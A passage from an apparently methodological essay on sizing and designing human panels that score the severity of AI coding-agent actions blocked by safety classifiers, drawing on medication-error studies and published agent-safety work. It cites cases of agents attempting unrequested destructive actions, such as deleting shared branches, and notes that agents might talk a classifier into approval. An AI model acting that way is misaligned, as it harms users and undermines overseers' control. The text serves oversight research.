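The standard error is the square root, 0.90 points. If 20 judges each score 20 different actions, so that 400 actions get one score each, the variance is

5.33/400 + 3/20 + 4/400 = 0.17

and the standard error is 0.42. Almost all of the improvement comes from the extra judges. If the original four had divided the 400 actions among themselves, the standard error would still have been 0.88, because the harshness of four people would still add 3/4 to the variance.

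Yet the second design is a poor way to learn about any one action:

| How the company uses 400 scores | Reliability for a verdict | Reliability for ranking | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four judges all score the same 100 actions | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| 20 judges score 400 actions once each | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| 20 judges share 100 actions, four judges to each | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.46 |

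If the company wants to rank the blocked actions, the same people should score all of them. If it wants to judge each action against a fixed cut-off, it can use whoever is on shift, because a judge's harshness counts as error whether or not the same people score every action. If it wants an average score, it should use as many different judges as it can find and ask each for only a few scores.

The third design suits a company that wants both verdicts and an average from the same scores. It gives up very little on the average and nothing on the verdicts, but it requires recruiting 20 judges.

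### Whether three or four judges would be enough

The medication studies recommended three or four judges, but that number may not be right for panels reviewing blocked agent actions. Doctors, nurses and pharmacists all know something about drugs, but a judge who understands cloud permissions may have no idea how serious it is to lose a training run. Judges could therefore disagree far more about which actions are dangerous.

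It is also harder to judge harm from a command alone than from a drug and a dose. Anthropic notes that sending the same code to a repository can be routine or a leak, depending on the repository. Its classifier now checks whether the destination is public and whether a reset would destroy unsaved work. Judges without such facts will each make different assumptions about the system.

The case mix is probably different too. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that, in a test on 10,000 real commands from employees, the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones, or about 40. To test the classifier on dangerous overreach, the company had only 52 actions, taken from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. A panel at such a company might therefore see many false alarms and few serious attempts. Judges could get a high reliability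 coefficient because the two groups are easy to separate, even if they agreed poorly on how to rank the serious attempts, which is the ranking engineers need.

These objections are right about the number, but the method doesn't depend on it. The company has to estimate the variance components from its own blocked actions and use these estimates to choose its panel size.

### What studies of AI systems have measured

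No published study appears to have measured how well people agree on the severity of blocked agent actions. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) grades agent actions from L0 (no harmful effect) to L6 (a chain of harmful actions that gets worse), but it puts every harmful attempt that a control blocked at L1. An attempt to delete one file would therefore get the same grade as an attempt to give an attacker access to a confidential document. A panel could instead choose the level that the action would have reached if nothing had stopped it, as researchers did with the NCC MERP index.

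Three AI models, rather than people, applied this scale to 188 records of agents under attack. Their agreement was very high, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.91 (a chance-corrected measure that suits ordered levels and several judges). But no record was at L1, and by the study's rule-based scoring, 94 were harmless and 79 were at L4, where the effect reaches another party or shared data. The alpha therefore mostly reflects how well the models told those two groups apart. All three models also made the same error on the only three chains that should have been an L6, rating each one L4.

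The closest human ratings come from *AgentBoundary* (2026), in which four people independently labelled each of 100 families of test scenarios. Pairs of annotators gave the same score, from 0 to 3, for the risk of an agent's commands 91.5% of the time. Counting scores one point apart as agreement raised the figure only to 91.7%. Nearly all the disagreements were therefore at least two points wide, which suggests that one person saw a danger the other missed or dismissed. The percentages aren't corrected for chance, and they would be high anyway if most scenarios were plainly safe.

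Other studies asked people whether an agent had behaved safely, which is an easier question than how much harm it could have done. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), two annotators agreed on 210 of 216 records when choosing between safe, unsafe and failed. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), two experts labeled 198 outputs from phone-use agents using three similar labels, and the 95% confidence interval for kappa was 0.69 to 0.85. For the 40 borderline outputs alone, the interval was 0.57 to 0.91, which is too wide to show whether borderline cases are harder.

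In *ATBench* (2026), three graduate students sorted 50 unsafe records by type of harm rather than severity, and matched the benchmark's own labels 80% to 88% of the time. These figures measure the students' agreement with the benchmark, not with each other. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), an AI model flagged harmful behaviour by agents that operate a computer, and three researchers upheld 79.5% of the flags by majority vote.

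*First, do NOHARM* (2025) collected 12,747 expert ratings of medical actions that an AI system might recommend, and reports "perfect or near-perfect concordance" for 84%. The researchers counted a recommendation as severe only if every expert rated it so, and otherwise moved it down a level. Requiring unanimity may understate how often AI advice is dangerous.

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, found much worse agreement. Three psychiatrists scored 360 replies that AI models gave to invented messages about mental health, after a 90-minute session in which they practised with the scales and discussed their differences. The reliability of one psychiatrist's score for the severity of potential harm was 0.186, with harshness counted as error, and for the average of three it was 0.406. Reaching 0.80 would take

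0.80/0.20 × (1 − 0.186)/0.186 = 17.5

or 18 psychiatrists. The confidence interval for the 0.186 runs from 0.102 to 0.272, which corresponds to anything from 11 to 36.

Part of the problem may have been that the cases were too similar. One psychiatrist's severity scores averaged 4.73 on a five-point scale, which leaves little room for scores to differ between replies. But the psychiatrists also disagreed on principle. In interviews, one put avoiding harm first, one cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and one stressed cultural context. Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging such scores produces a compromise that matches nobody's clinical judgment.

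The same could happen on a panel for blocked actions if a security engineer cares most about leaks and an operations engineer about outages. Eighteen judges would give a stable average, but that average would depend on how many of each kind of engineer the company had invited. It is better to set a policy on how leaks compare with outages before scoring starts, and write it into the scale.

Generalizability theory has begun to appear in work on AI safety, though not for this purpose. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) calculated the generalizability coefficient for ratings of AI models. The coefficient was at least 0.80 on every dimension except one concerning safety, where it was 0.60. The researchers attributed the lower value to the models scoring almost equally well, not to poor agreement between raters.

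*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested whether a safety ranking of five models would hold if the benchmark or the software around the model changed, and got a coefficient of 0.25. The 95% confidence interval was 0 to 0.88, so five models were far too few to answer the question. *ASSERT* (2026), a method for auditing AI systems, mentions the theory as a possible complement but reports no variance components. None of the three works estimates how much of the spread in severity scores for agent actions comes from the people doing the scoring.

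Some researchers and developers let AI models score severity instead. *CAPSafe* (2026), a benchmark for robots and other embodied agents, averages the scores of two models whose rankings of hazards correlated at 0.94. People agreed with the models' order in 28 of the 30 pairs of hazards they checked. But each pair came from two different severity levels, so the check left out hazards that were close in severity.

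Anthropic had a model grade flagged Claude Code sessions from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database. It found unrequested harm of 7 or more in 6.3% of the sessions in which users approved commands by hand and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The post does not report how reliable the grades were. The same model graded both groups, so if it was consistently too harsh, that would have affected both. But it could still have distorted the gap if it misread one kind of session more often than the other.

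### A pilot study

A company can find out how many judges it needs by having a group of judges score a small set of its own blocked actions. These should be a random sample taken as the blocks occur, such as every tenth one, because the ones people remember are likely to be the most alarming. Taking only one action per session prevents a persistent agent from filling much of the sample with similar blocks. Claude Code, for example, hands control back to the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

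If only 5% of blocked actions are serious, a random sample of 50 will contain two or three on average, and about one such sample in 13 will contain none. The company can add some actions that look serious to the sample, as long as it excludes them when estimating the average.

Somebody then has to describe each action for the judges, including what the command would have changed, whether there was a backup and who else used the system. Preferably, they should do this the day the action is blocked, because these facts may be impossible to recover a month later. The description should probably leave out the agent's own explanation, since a persuasive one could sway the whole panel in the same direction. Anthropic hides the agent's messages from its classifier so that the agent can't talk it into approving something, and found that adding those messages and the results of earlier commands made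 the classifier less accurate.

The judges should score harm separately from permission. In one incident Anthropic describes, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" and it tried to delete branches on the shared server. Two judges might expect the same damage but score it differently because one thinks the user asked for the deletion. Anthropic also graded flagged sessions on a second scale for how explicitly the user had requested the action, and a panel could do the same.

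It would also help to mix in some actions that the safeguard allowed, without telling the judges which ones. If they know that every case was blocked, they may assume that every case was dangerous.

The panel needs judges from several backgrounds, because the three actions inside Anthropic alone involved confidential data, computing jobs and access rights. A reasonable pilot might have three judges from security, three from operations and three from the domain the actions affect, such as the team running the training jobs. All nine should score every action independently, including those outside their specialty. A company with several very different domains may need a pilot for each.

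With 50 actions, the nine judges produce 450 scores, from which the company can estimate the variance components. If the estimates matched the illustrative values, the usual 95% confidence interval for the judge component of 3 would run from about 1.3 to 11, ignoring any differences between the backgrounds. Adding more actions would barely narrow the interval, because there would still be only nine judges. Fifteen judges who each scored 30 actions would take the same total time and narrow it to between 1.5 and 7.7, but the estimate of the case component would be less certain. The company should choose the number of judges using the upper end of the interval and repeat the calculation as scores accumulate.

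Finally, the company should keep about 30 of the pilot actions and have the panel score them again every few months, mixed in with new ones. This detects drift, a gradual change in how harshly the judges score. Suppose that a panel of four rescores 30 actions and that, as before, noise makes up 1 of the 4 points in the remainder. The judges' settled opinions are the same both times, so the standard error of the change in the average is

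√(2 × 1 / (4 × 30)) = 0.13

A shift of more than about a quarter of a point is then unlikely to be noise. If new judges replaced all four, the average would typically shift by about √(3/4 + 3/4) = 1.2 points from differences in harshness alone. The fixed set lets the company measure that shift and subtract it. Unless the descriptions stay exactly the same, including the state of the backups, the judges will be scoring different cases.

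### What the scoring costs

If four judges score 1,000 blocked actions and take one minute for each, the work takes

1,000 × 4 × 1 / 60 = 67 judge-hours

Judges scored each medication error in about a minute, but from descriptions of a sentence or two. A blocked action may come with a long log and involve an unfamiliar system, so ten minutes seems more realistic unless somebody writes a short summary first. At ten minutes each, 4,000 scores would take about 667 hours.

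The few published figures suggest that the number of cases is manageable. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent. The agent carried out 9,280 inside a restricted environment and needed approval for the other 720. A second AI agent approved 713 of these and denied seven. At that rate, about 1.4 million actions would produce 1,000 blocked ones. The denials were final without any human panel. The agent then found a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

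OpenAI has also had people review conversations flagged by an AI monitor, though these are not the same as blocked actions. According to IT Brief UK, the monitor covered tens of millions of records of internal coding work over five months and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests. OpenAI's safety oversight and security incident teams reviewed the alerts. If four people had each spent ten minutes on every alert, the reviews would have taken about 133 hours a month, or most of one full-time job.

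A company that needs only the average can use much less of its judges' time. At ten minutes per score, the 400 scores from 20 judges take 67 hours, a tenth of the time four judges need to score all 1,000 actions. The 400 scores also give a more precise estimate of the average.

Long sessions may make the scores worse. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one request for permission in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. These testers were busy with other work and didn't know what the study was measuring, so a panel whose only task is to judge severity should do better. Still, it would be sensible to keep sessions short and give each judge the actions in a different order, so that the same ones don't always come last.

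### Scoring similar actions as a group

In *Assessing the severity of medication administration errors identified in an observational study*, grouping reduced the Brazilian panel's list from 203 errors to 67. At the same rate, 1,000 blocked actions would become 330. If four judges each spent a minute per item, they would need a combined 22 hours instead of 67.

The saving depends on how similar the actions in a group really are. Suppose that 4 of the 5.33 points in the illustrative case component come from differences between groups and 1.33 from differences within them. The 330 actions that the judges read keep a reliability of 0.84 for ranking. For the other 670, which receive a copied score, the squared correlation between that score and the action's own universe score is

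4² / (5.33 × (5.33 + 4/4)) = 0.47

A single judge who read all 1,000 actions would reach 0.57 on each, in 17 hours instead of 22. With these made-up figures, grouping would be hardly better than using one judge, and the copied scores would be worse.

Two actions can look alike but differ greatly in severity, such as deleting a directory that has a backup and deleting one that doesn't. The company should therefore group actions by what they would have affected and whether anyone could have undone them, as well as by command. Repeated attempts at the same action in one session are the safest to group, because the target and circumstances hardly change. Scoring a few dozen actions separately would show how much accuracy the company is losing by grouping.

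### Adding judges near the cut-off

When the purpose is a verdict, most of the scores are spent on actions that are nowhere near the cut-off. Two judges could score every action first, and the company could call in two more only when the mean of the first two is within 1.5 points of the cut-off. With the illustrative components, an average severity of 5 and a cut-off of 7, about 314 of 1,000 actions would go to the second pair. If the scores are normally distributed, the results are:

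| Judges | Severe actions missed | False alarms | Hours at one minute | Hours at ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two for every action | 54 | 111 | 33 | 333 |
| Two, then two more near the cut-off | 45 | 81 | 44 | 438 |
| Four for every action | 44 | 77 | 67 | 667 |

The staged panel makes only about five more mistakes than the full panel of four, with two-thirds of the work. If the company acts at a lower score because missing a severe action is worse than a false alarm, it should also lower the band of scores that triggers extra judges.

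If the first two judges are both badly wrong about an action, it never reaches the second pair. For example, both may give the deletion of a directory a 3 because neither knows it held the only copy of some records. If the first pair is fixed and both judges happen to be lenient, this would happen across many actions. The company can rotate the first pair, choose two judges with different backgrounds, and also send a random one in twenty of the clear cases to the second pair. The second pair shouldn't know which cases are borderline, or they may give those cases middling scores.

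When staged scoring gives some actions two judges and others four, the averages have different standard errors, so ranking them together ignores that some are less precise. To calculate average severity, the company should use only the first two scores of each action, because it used those scores to choose which actions got more.
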